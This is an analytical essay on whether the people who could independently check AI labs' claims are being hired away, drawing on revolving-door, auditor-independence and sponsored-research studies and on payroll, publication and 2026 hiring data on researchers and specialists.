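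Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations from other inventors than those granted by their colleagues, except when the patents belonged to future or prospective employers. Kempf describes a similar pattern in analysts who were accurate but had a lapse in their final year. It seems that industry tends to hire capable people, and that they can make exceptions for the firms that hire them. An evaluator's excellent general record is therefore weak evidence of how she treated the lab she later joined.

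The SEC researchers tested for special treatment, for example by checking whether lawyers were gentler with law firms that had worked alongside their future employer. Most of these tests supported the skill-signalling theory, so differences between the jobs may also help explain the different results. An SEC lawyer argues in the open against law firms that may want to hire her as a litigator, so being tough shows them she has the skill they need. A patent examiner works alone on hundreds of files, and a law firm that wants her for her knowledge of the office gains nothing when she rejects its applications.

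Other reviews also find that the evidence varies by agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) discusses the patent findings alongside work by Randall and Thomas, who argue that moves by heads of SEC divisions may expose regulators to cultural biases. That would be a form of the cultural capture Kwak describes, which counts of fines and grants are poorly suited to detecting. If everyone at an agency came to share the industry's outlook, those who left and those who stayed would be equally lenient, so comparing them would not reveal the capture.

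### When the client chooses and pays the auditor

An evaluator can depend on a company without wanting to work there. Most credit rating agencies earn their fees from the borrowers they rate. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied firms whose loans become more expensive when their rating falls. The agencies were less likely to downgrade these firms, and slower to do it, when a downgrade would raise the firm's borrowing costs, particularly if the firm was one of an agency's most profitable clients. Legal settlements between the main agencies and the US government did not stop this.

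Such studies are limited because nobody assigns clients to rating agencies at random. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers did randomly assign industrial plants to pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on this two-year experiment, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

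Since 1996 Gujarat had required such plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit cost plants about 24,000 rupees on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

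The researchers left about half the plants under this system and changed four things for the others, 233 in all:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants themselves.
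4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared an auditor's reading for each pollutant, *a*, with the repeat reading, *b*, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, σ:

Δ = (a − b) / σ

They averaged this figure across the water pollutants and across the air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's results matched those from the repeat visit. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

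Late in the second year, the researchers also took repeat readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, they reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspicious. The table gives the share of particulate readings that lay between 75% and 100% of the limit.

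| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some remained, as the gap in the second row shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at the plants that had hired them. This shows that auditors responded to the change in how they were chosen, paid and checked, rather than dishonest auditors being replaced by honest ones.

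Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with most of the improvement in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

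Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but other things might have changed at the same time. The researchers argue that the parts support one another, since an auditor given only higher pay could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. The experiment was also short, and over a longer period plants might have found ways to influence the people who did the checking. By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

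Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India adopted national audit rules in 2025 that include random assignment of auditors, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). But Mongabay India reports that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid.

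### Bias without false data

The auditors in Gujarat made up numbers, but medical research shows that funding can affect results even when the methods look sound. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did no worse on standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had properly randomised their patients.

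Companies may sponsor trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, so some of this difference could arise without bias. But a sponsor can also choose a weak treatment for comparison, or measure the outcome most likely to improve. In the review, the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. A lab could influence an outside evaluation in the same ways. For example, it could ask a biologist to test only a task on which its model is known to be weak, and her report would be misleading even though every number in it was correct.

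### How far the findings apply to AI evaluation

A lab that chooses and pays its own testers is in much the same position as a plant in Gujarat under the old system. An evaluator who refuses the lab's money still depends on the lab for access, so refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem. The experiment suggests that recruiting people of good character isn't enough, because the same auditors were honest under one system and dishonest under the other.

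AI evaluators also face a pay gap. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent lawyer in private practice can start at $160,000. The gap may be larger for AI evaluators because labs can offer stock as well as a salary. None of these studies shows that leniency grows with the pay gap, but the patent study shows that it grows when employers are hiring. The labs are now hiring domain experts, so patent examiners' behaviour in strong hiring years is probably a better guide to how AI evaluators will behave than their average behaviour.

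The small number of frontier labs could make this problem worse. A patent examiner handles applications from many law firms and might realistically join only a few of them, whereas an evaluator of frontier models may see every lab she tests as a possible employer. Her leniency would then be harder to detect, because the patent study compared examiners' treatment of future employers with their treatment of firms they had no prospect of joining, and she may have no such comparison group. But reputations are easier to follow in a small market. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, though they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without a regulator.

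It is less clear that the SEC lawyers' toughness would carry over to AI evaluators. Charges and damages are public, so every law firm in the field could see which SEC lawyers were effective, but an AI evaluator whose contract keeps her findings private can impress only the lab that owns the model.

The Gujarat scheme relied on a settled standard, which has no close equivalent in AI. The limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and checkers measured the same substance at the same place with the same equipment. In AI, two competent teams can test whether the same model helps with biological weapons and honestly reach different answers, because one wrote better prompts or set a different threshold for danger. A repeat test that disagreed with the first would not prove that anyone had lied. A bonus for agreement could even do harm by encouraging evaluators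 to copy one another's methods and miss the same faults.

Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate from the regulator, and they knew that they could lose the right to work if they filed a false report. Most AI evaluators hold no comparable licence, so a lenient report mainly puts their reputation at risk, and only if somebody notices. They also usually can't count on a regulator to act on what they find. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were those that feared losing their electricity. A lab may still fix a fault because it wants a safer model or fears bad publicity, but these reasons are weaker and depend on the lab's own judgement of how much the fault matters.

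## Payroll and publication data on AI researchers who leave universities

Nobody keeps a register of the people who could check an AI lab's claims, so it is hard to tell whether their number is falling. The best substitute is data on AI researchers at universities, many of whom have the skill to test models and don't answer to the labs. Several large studies have measured how many of them leave for industry and what they publish afterwards.

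Publication lists are a poor way to follow AI researchers who leave universities. Those who join companies publish less, so they tend to disappear from the lists soon after they move. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by linking papers to the wage records that American employers file for unemployment insurance. They followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

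A paper gives an author's name and workplace but no birth date or home address, so the economists searched Census Bureau records for people of that name within 50 miles of the workplace. The search often turned up several candidates, and they then looked for the one who had received a wage from that employer within two years of the paper's publication. They matched 63% of the author entries this way. They classed people as AI researchers if they published most often in AI or a closely related subject, such as computer vision or data science.

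The wage records cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs in the United States and show what people earn whether or not they publish. They leave out many consulting fees, some PhD stipends and everyone who works abroad, including Google DeepMind's staff in London. The study also counts every employer other than a college or university as industry. A professor who left Stanford to test models at METR would therefore be counted as moving to industry, even though the move would have increased outside scrutiny.

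### Pay and departures

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Part of this rise may come from how the study counts people. Anyone who has written a paper remains a researcher in the data, so former students who published once and then took ordinary programming jobs accumulate in the industry total. That would help explain why industry employed 68% of the researchers but produced only 32% of the papers.

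The economists counted 3,800 AI researchers at universities at the start of the period and 12,000 around 2020. Universities' share of researchers still fell because the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

Pay diverged most among the highest earners. The table shows how much a researcher had to earn, in 2015 dollars, to be in the top 1% or top 10% of her sector.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
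|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The gap at the top 1% grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, compared with 75% growth among scientists in all fields. The industry figures are probably too low, because wage records include stock options only once an employee has exercised them and omit any later gain on the shares. The records also end before the largest offers. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security.

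A typical researcher who leaves gains much less than readers might infer from the table. Three years after moving to industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than similar colleagues who had moved between universities.

Departures rose along with industry pay. About 2.2% of university AI researchers left for industry in 2010, and 3.4% left in 2021. Most of those who left were young. The annual rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6% among researchers under 40, and from 0.8% to 1.1% among older researchers.

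After 2017, young researchers increasingly went to large, established firms, which the economists define as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The economists connect the change to Google's publication that year of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which gave an advantage to companies with a lot of data and computing power. But Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may only reflect its move into the established category. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as established firms.

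About 70% of the researchers who left universities were still in industry within five years. At most 30% returned to American universities in that time, and the true share may be lower because some may have moved abroad or stopped working.

Other academics stay at their university and take a company job on the side. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true figures are higher because the records miss most consultants. In a simple headcount, all these people would count as outsiders, even if some get part of their income from a company whose claims they might want to check.

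### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues studied how a move to industry changes a researcher's output by comparing people who left academia with people who changed universities. People who change jobs may be unusually ambitious or restless, so comparing leavers with colleagues who stayed in their jobs would have mixed the effects of those traits with the effect of industry. The economists matched the two groups by field, age and year. They looked at moves between 2004 and 2018 and excluded people who returned to academia within about three years.

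Before the move, researchers who left universities wrote an average of 2.09 papers a year, and 65% of them published something in a given year. Three years after it, their paper output had fallen by about 65% relative to the comparison group, or roughly 1.4 papers a year each, and the share who published anything was down by 30 percentage points. Their patents rose by 530%, but from an average of only 0.06 a year, so the increase was roughly 0.3 patents a year each.

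The patents don't replace the papers for outside scrutiny, because a patent describes an invention and readers can't use it to check whether a company's model is safe or its published test results are right.

### Conference decisions as a natural experiment

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses the decisions of an AI conference to test whether companies draw researchers out of universities or whether those who leave always wanted an industry job. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu matched about 150,000 of the people who had published papers at 89 computer science conferences to online career profiles. Self-written profiles are less reliable than wage records, but they cover other countries and name the employer. The study focuses on six "top firms": Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM.

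Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked at one of these firms three years later and 26% had tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%. These trends alone don't show whether the firms were recruiting harder or graduates' views of academic life had changed.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes every submitted paper, along with the referees' scores and the final decision. Referees score papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning just good enough to accept. Most papers that average below 5 are rejected and most above 6.5 are accepted, but in between, the decision depends a lot on which editor handles the paper. In 2014 NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had different editors judge the same papers, and one editor rejected 60% of the papers the other accepted. Two researchers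 with equally good papers can therefore get different results largely by luck.

Miserocchi and colleagues took nearly 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020 and did not already work at a top firm. They could not simply compare accepted authors with rejected ones, because the accepted papers were much better, with a typical score of 6.3 against 4.0. Instead, they estimated each author's probability of acceptance, p, from the paper's scores and the author's age, education, career and earlier publications. They then gave each rejected author a weight:

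w = p / (1 − p)

A rejected author who had a 75% chance of acceptance counts as three people, and one who had a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. After this weighting, the rejected authors match the accepted ones on average in every characteristic used to calculate the weights.

The last step was to compare how the two groups' careers changed. If A is the share of accepted authors at top firms and R is the weighted share of rejected authors, before (0) and after (1) the conference, then:

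effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

Subtracting the change among rejected authors removes whatever would have happened to similar researchers anyway, such as a general hiring boom.

Having a paper accepted made authors 2.9 percentage points more likely to work at a top firm a year later, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely after two or three years. The effect reached 9.4 points for students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a PhD), but was about 2 points for established academics. Among students and postdocs, only men had a lasting increase in their likelihood of working at a top firm. Women with an accepted paper became more likely to get a tenure-track job instead.

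The method assumes that the two groups don't differ in any important unmeasured way. Even after the weighting, accepted papers scored 0.38 points higher on average, so a little of the effect could come from better work rather than from acceptance itself. Still, the result is good evidence that companies actively recruit people who have just shown their ability in public, especially before they settle into an academic career.

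### Papers that never appeared

Miserocchi and colleagues estimated how much published research the public loses when researchers join top firms. They compared these researchers with others who took tenure-track jobs, following both groups for five years before and after their first move. By the fifth year after the move, those who joined top firms were publishing an estimated 57% less than they otherwise would have. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science.

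From this they calculate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other computer science papers are published each year because researchers choose top firms over universities. They treat these totals with caution. Researchers who hope for a company job may publish unusually fast beforehand, which would exaggerate the later drop. But the future recruits' output was growing faster than their peers', and if that growth would have continued at a university, the true loss is larger than the totals suggest.

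The overall decline is close to the one in the payroll study, which used different records and a different comparison group. This makes it less likely that the fall in publishing is just a result of how either dataset was built.

One category in the study is closer than the others to the fields that concern domain experts. It combines computer security, computational biology, economic aspects of computing, and research on how people use computers. The recruits' output in this category fell by 86%, but they had previously written only about one such paper per person every 24 years, so it takes roughly 27 moves to lose one paper a year. Miserocchi and colleagues argue that the loss of security researchers reduces independent scrutiny, but they counted papers without checking how many tested a company's claims.

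The effect on quality is less clear. After joining a top firm, researchers were about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any work that others cited, but more likely to write an AI paper that ranked in the top tenth for citations. Companies may be publishing their best work and keeping the rest private.

In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Roman Jurowetzki and three co-authors used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, to study moves from universities to industry. They found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that after these scholars moved, their work tended to become less novel and have less impact. Some decline is to be expected in any group of people who move at a high point in their careers, since few would have kept up that pace wherever they worked.

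Schneier and Sanders quote this study's finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The figure comes from a model based on nearly seven million papers, and it compares people who differ in both career length and citations. Most highly cited young researchers may still stay, because a hundred times a very small probability can still be small.

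*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers in industry received twice as many citations as academics but published less. This is consistent with a fall in impact after researchers move to industry, because companies hire people who are already highly cited.

### New PhDs and the building of large models

Universities can replace some of the researchers they lose with new graduates, and lately they have kept more of those graduates. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went to academia. The report also says that the share going to industry stayed flat, but that share would have fallen if academia took all of the growth, so the report probably means the number. It puts the 2024 shares at 62.75% for industry, 31.59% for academia and less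 than 5% for government.

The often-repeated estimate that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry, found in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), is therefore out of date for North America. It is too early to call this a lasting reversal, because many academic jobs for new graduates are temporary and the ICLR results suggest that companies can recruit people most easily at this stage.

Universities have lost far more ground in building large models than in employing researchers. In a 2023 *Science* paper covered by Today in the Markets, Nur Ahmed and two colleagues found that companies' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, leaving 4% for everyone else, including universities. Companies also produced over 90% of the wider group of "notable" models in 2025, according to United Nations University.

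According to the article, academics who can't rebuild a company's model can't easily probe or audit it. Companies have made this harder by withholding details. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes. But keeping more researchers at universities would not have solved the problem, because few universities can afford the computing power to train such a model. Outsiders can test a model without rebuilding it if the company gives them enough access.

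### From fewer papers to less scrutiny

These studies show convincingly that researchers publish less after they join companies, but this does not establish that companies face less scrutiny. Most AI papers propose a method or report an improvement, and only some test a company's claims. If one in fifty of the 1,050 AI papers missing each year would have tested such a claim, the public loses 21 of these tests a year. That could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether other people make the same checks. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* called in 2021 for a way to measure what happens to public-interest research when researchers leave, and the later studies don't provide one.

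The growth in the number of university researchers is the best reason to doubt that scrutiny has declined. A field that has tripled in size can easily replace the 3.4% of researchers who leave each year, but the replacements may be less able or less experienced. Akcigit and colleagues suspect that much of the growth came from PhD students and part-time teachers. Still, the median age of AI researchers at universities stayed at about 42, so experienced people have not disappeared.

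Having more experts can make up for some loss of skill. In the simple model of error-checking used earlier, sixty experts who each have a 5% chance of finding an error are almost as likely to catch it as thirty who each have a 10% chance, provided the newcomers don't all tend to miss the same errors.

Losing a professor also affects the people she would have taught. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, whose work appears in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), counted 221 professors at North American universities who accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, about fifteen a year. They found that the departures reduced the quantity and quality of innovation by the universities' former students, as measured by the start-ups those students founded. They did not study whether the students became less able to evaluate AI, though losing a good teacher could plausibly have that effect.

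Universities also benefit when researchers move to companies. Google's researchers published the transformer openly, and academics have built on it widely. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that professors can keep producing high-quality work while they collaborate with companies, and some of those who leave eventually return with knowledge they could not have gained outside industry. These benefits to science help scrutiny only if the researchers remain free to criticise the companies they worked with. *Towards Industrial Convergence* also cites studies finding that AI research involving companies covers a narrower range of tasks and methods.

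All of this evidence concerns AI researchers, and most of it predates the recent hiring of domain experts. The payroll records end in 2021 and the career profiles in 2023. Since 2022, the research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*. Some of the new staff came from rival labs, so these rates don't measure how many academics left universities.

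The payroll study includes scientists in every field, which gives some idea of how biologists or economists behaved before the labs wanted to hire them. Moving to industry raised these scientists' pay by 23% relative to moving between universities, compared with 63% for AI researchers. The scientists were also no more likely to hold a second job after 2017 than before. Most domain experts therefore had less financial reason to move to industry than AI researchers did. If the labs now offer virologists the kind of pay they offer AI researchers, virologists' past behaviour will be a poor guide to how many leave.

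## Counts of specialists hired by the labs

The only figures for specialists hired in 2026 come from lists that journalists, bloggers and an automated search tool compiled from announcements and news stories. No published payroll or LinkedIn count appears to sort the labs' recruits by field. The lists are good for identifying individual recruits but poor for estimating how many specialists have moved.

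### What the lists count

*The Atlantic* counted at least 22 professors from leading American universities who left or took leave in 2026 to work at four AI labs. The magazine's rough count of current and former professors working at four leading labs was at least 80, according to 爱范儿's Chinese article *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The 80 include people who left academia years ago. Both figures are minimums because reporters can count only the moves they hear about. The count of 80 had been published by 30 July, so it leaves out anyone the labs have hired since.

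Professors are also a small share of the AI researchers who leave universities for industry. According to the payroll study, about 400 researchers made that move from American universities in 2021. Most were young, and few were probably well known enough to appear on a magazine's list.

The Information, a technology news site, compiled its own list, which 张 summarises in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. Maissam Barkeshli, a physicist, joined Anthropic the same month, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. Four names can't show a trend, but Koyejo and Li matter more to scrutiny than a headcount suggests because, unlike most computer science professors, they have tested how easily users can get a lab's models to produce toxic, biased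 or private material. They helped write *DecodingTrust*, which reported such tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.

It is hard to say whether the 22 departures *The Atlantic* counted in a year are unusual. The best baseline is Gofman and Jin's study of departing professors, whose published version lowers the count for 2004 to 2018 from 221 to 211. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. That is about ten a year to industry, less than half *The Atlantic*'s figure, but the two counts cover different groups. Gofman and Jin counted only AI professors and included every company, whereas *The Atlantic* counted professors of any subject and only four companies. A fifteen-year average also does not show whether departures rose towards the end of the period.

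Counting rules can change a total severalfold. Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble*, a tally built from news coverage by an automated tool, lists 48 researchers who moved directly between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* covers nearly the same period and lists 14. The longer tally includes at least ten people who went from OpenAI to Meta, eight of them in June 2025.

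Announcements on social media can also be wrong. In May a post saying that Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, had joined Anthropic spread widely before people realised it was false, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

### Where the recruits come from

The effect of a hire on outside scrutiny depends on where the person worked before, a distinction often missing from headlines. When a professor joins a lab, the public loses someone who was free to dispute the lab's claims, even if she never did.

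When a researcher moves from one lab to another, the number of experts outside the labs stays the same. All of Keenable's moves are between labs, as are some of the year's most famous ones, such as Noam Shazeer's from Google to OpenAI in June. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the labs as hiring from "the same small pool of researchers". Hiring from one another reduces their need to recruit from outside.

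Fewer experts move to the labs from government bodies and non-profits than from universities, but each departure probably weakens outside scrutiny more. Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for example, already knew how to test frontier models when they left Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute for OpenAI. A count of professors would not include them.

Many other recruits come from ordinary technology companies. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, about five times *The Atlantic*'s total for professors at four labs. Few of them are likely to have checked OpenAI's claims about its models while at Apple.

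### Economics

Economics has the clearest cluster of moves out of universities. Chad Jones of Stanford joined Anthropic's internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, on 30 June to study AI and economic growth. Anton Korinek left the University of Virginia for Anthropic, and Alexander Imas left the University of Chicago for Google. Ronnie Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke, was already OpenAI's chief economist. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) lists Jones and Andrew Hall as Stanford business professors who will be away this year.

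A count of hires leaves out some economists who have ties to a lab. On 9 July, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He is not on Anthropic's staff, but few people would treat him as an independent judge of its research on jobs.

The departures of Imas, Jones and Korinek matter because all three had published on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI, a subject few economists know well. Otherwise, three or four departures would hardly matter to economics as a whole. Molly Kinder, the former Brookings researcher, told Tiku that there isn't an "endless bench" of experts who understand the technology and have the public's trust. She also expects the new recruits to push their employers to release more data, which would help the economists who stayed outside.

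### Biology and weapons

The best-known scientist to change jobs this year moved from one AI lab to another, so his move did not reduce the number of experts outside the labs. John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In June he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). By his own account he was leading the AlphaFold team six months after finishing his PhD, so he had spent almost his whole career inside a lab. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, then followed him to Anthropic.

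Jumper's case also shows the risk of sorting recruits by field. According to 爱范儿's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the past year, and almost a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. Before they left, Jumper and Adler spent time on a team improving AI's ability to write code. A list would describe them as experts in protein science, but readers could infer little from that about what either lab wanted them to do. Google's Pushmeet Kohli replied that its science teams had widened their work, not changed direction.

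The labs are also recruiting people who could judge whether a model helps someone make a weapon, a different group from those who study proteins. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives, with a doctorate in chemistry or a similar subject, at $245,000 to $285,000 a year. OpenAI advertised for someone to lead research on chemical and biological risk, at $460,000 or more plus shares. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) reports both advertisements. Konrad also searched LinkedIn for people in jobs focused on chemical weapons and explosives at other AI start-ups, and found none.

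A job advertisement shows that a lab wants to hire a specialist, but it doesn't show that one has left an outside institution. OpenAI could have filled its post from a university or a government laboratory, or from another AI lab, which would not have reduced the number of outside experts. Konrad notes that the labs already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, and that Google DeepMind had advertised a biosecurity post more than a year earlier.

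It is hard to count the comparable experts who remain outside the labs. Many of the people who know most about weapons work for governments, under secrecy rules that would stop them from publicly disputing a system card. Losing one university biologist who can speak openly to a lab could harm public scrutiny more than losing several government specialists who can't, though the specialists may matter more to an AI safety institute.

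### Computer security, mathematics and physics

There is very little evidence for computer security. Nicholas Carlini, known for finding ways to attack AI models, announced in 2025 that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, which was another move between labs. *‘Anthropic’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists his post. Bo Li's move to Meta is a better example of a loss, because her research at Illinois dealt with attacks on AI systems. Computer security is a large profession, and most of its members work for companies, banks and governments unconnected to the frontier labs. But many of them have never tried to break a language model's safeguards, so the relevant group is much smaller.

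The specialists hired by the labs include Jacob Tsimerman in mathematics and Barkeshli in physics. An article in 爱范儿 reports more broadly that OpenAI recruits people who work on black holes, string theory and pure mathematics, while Anthropic hires physicists, economists and philosophers. The article gives no numbers for any of these subjects.

Losing mathematicians probably does less damage to scrutiny than losing economists. When a lab publishes a proof, any competent mathematician can go through it line by line, and software can check it if it is written in a formal language. The lab can't hide the evidence without withholding the proof. A claim that AI will raise wages can't be checked this way, because it depends on data and assumptions that reasonable people dispute. Tsimerman's absence may matter more for questions about AI risk, which he had also written about, than for checking a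 lab's theorems.

### Philosophy

Philosophers have made the most open attempt to count their colleagues at AI labs. In March, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) listed four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, and readers added others in the comments. With those additions and a July update, the page lists fourteen people with philosophical training at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and about half as many at non-profits such as Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems.

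This method finds people whom other philosophers know and remember, but is likely to miss a recent graduate who joined a lab under a technical job title. It also groups together very different jobs. One of the fourteen is a lawyer at Anthropic who had done most of a philosophy doctorate, and one reader who commented consults occasionally, arguing with a model about moral dilemmas and writing up its mistakes. The page doesn't list what most of the fourteen did before, so they can't all be counted as losses to universities.

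Ben Levinstein was a tenured associate professor at the University of Illinois who worked on decision theory and the philosophy of AI. He went to Anthropic on leave and then decided to give up his post and stay, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*. The blog asked whether he was the first tenured philosopher to leave for an AI company. Readers replied that Lisa Miracchi Titus had given up a tenured job to work at Meta.

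Harvey Lederman kept more of his ties to academia. In July he announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and on the character of its models. He was on leave from the University of Texas and said he would continue teaching at New York University. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at about the same time that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers. If he meant this literally, several of those hires have not been publicly named.

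Philosophy departments still employ far more philosophers than the labs do, and philosophers need less access than biologists to criticise much of what a lab says. A philosopher anywhere can read a lab's published rules for a model and object to them. The loss of outside critics is likely to be most noticeable on narrow questions where a handful of people do much of the work, such as how to tell whether a model has interests of its own.

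### Departures from the labs

A fair count would also include people who leave the labs. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in a *New York Times* article that criticised the company's approach to advertising, according to Memorandum. Pamela Mishkin left OpenAI's economic research team in May. Hitzig and Mishkin, who both had inside knowledge of OpenAI's economic work, left in roughly the same half-year that three economics professors joined labs.

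This doesn't mean economics lost only one person. The professors had long records of independent work, while Hitzig and Mishkin know how a lab collects its data and decides what to study, which the professors could only have guessed at from outside. How much Hitzig and Mishkin can add depends on what their contracts let them say. Press accounts can also overstate the importance of a departure. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma had not been its head of safety, according to *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*, tfa.ph's copy of the CNN report.

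Some large departures from AI labs add few experts outside the labs. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers have left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since SpaceX bought it. But Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI company, hired some of them. Measuring the effect on scrutiny would mean tracing where each person went.

Other people move back and forth between the labs and outside jobs, or hold both at once. The philosopher David Kinney wrote on Daily Nous that he was a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while he held jobs at Yale and then at Washington University. A count of departures would either miss him or wrongly treat him as having left academia entirely.

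### Estimating the number who could judge a claim

The 22 professors on *The Atlantic*'s list are best compared with the number of people who could assess a frontier lab's claims. They are far fewer than one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands of professors at American universities, but hardly any of those professors could make such an assessment. Nobody has published the number of people who could for any field, but it can be estimated. The economics of AI is a good field to try because economists post their papers publicly.

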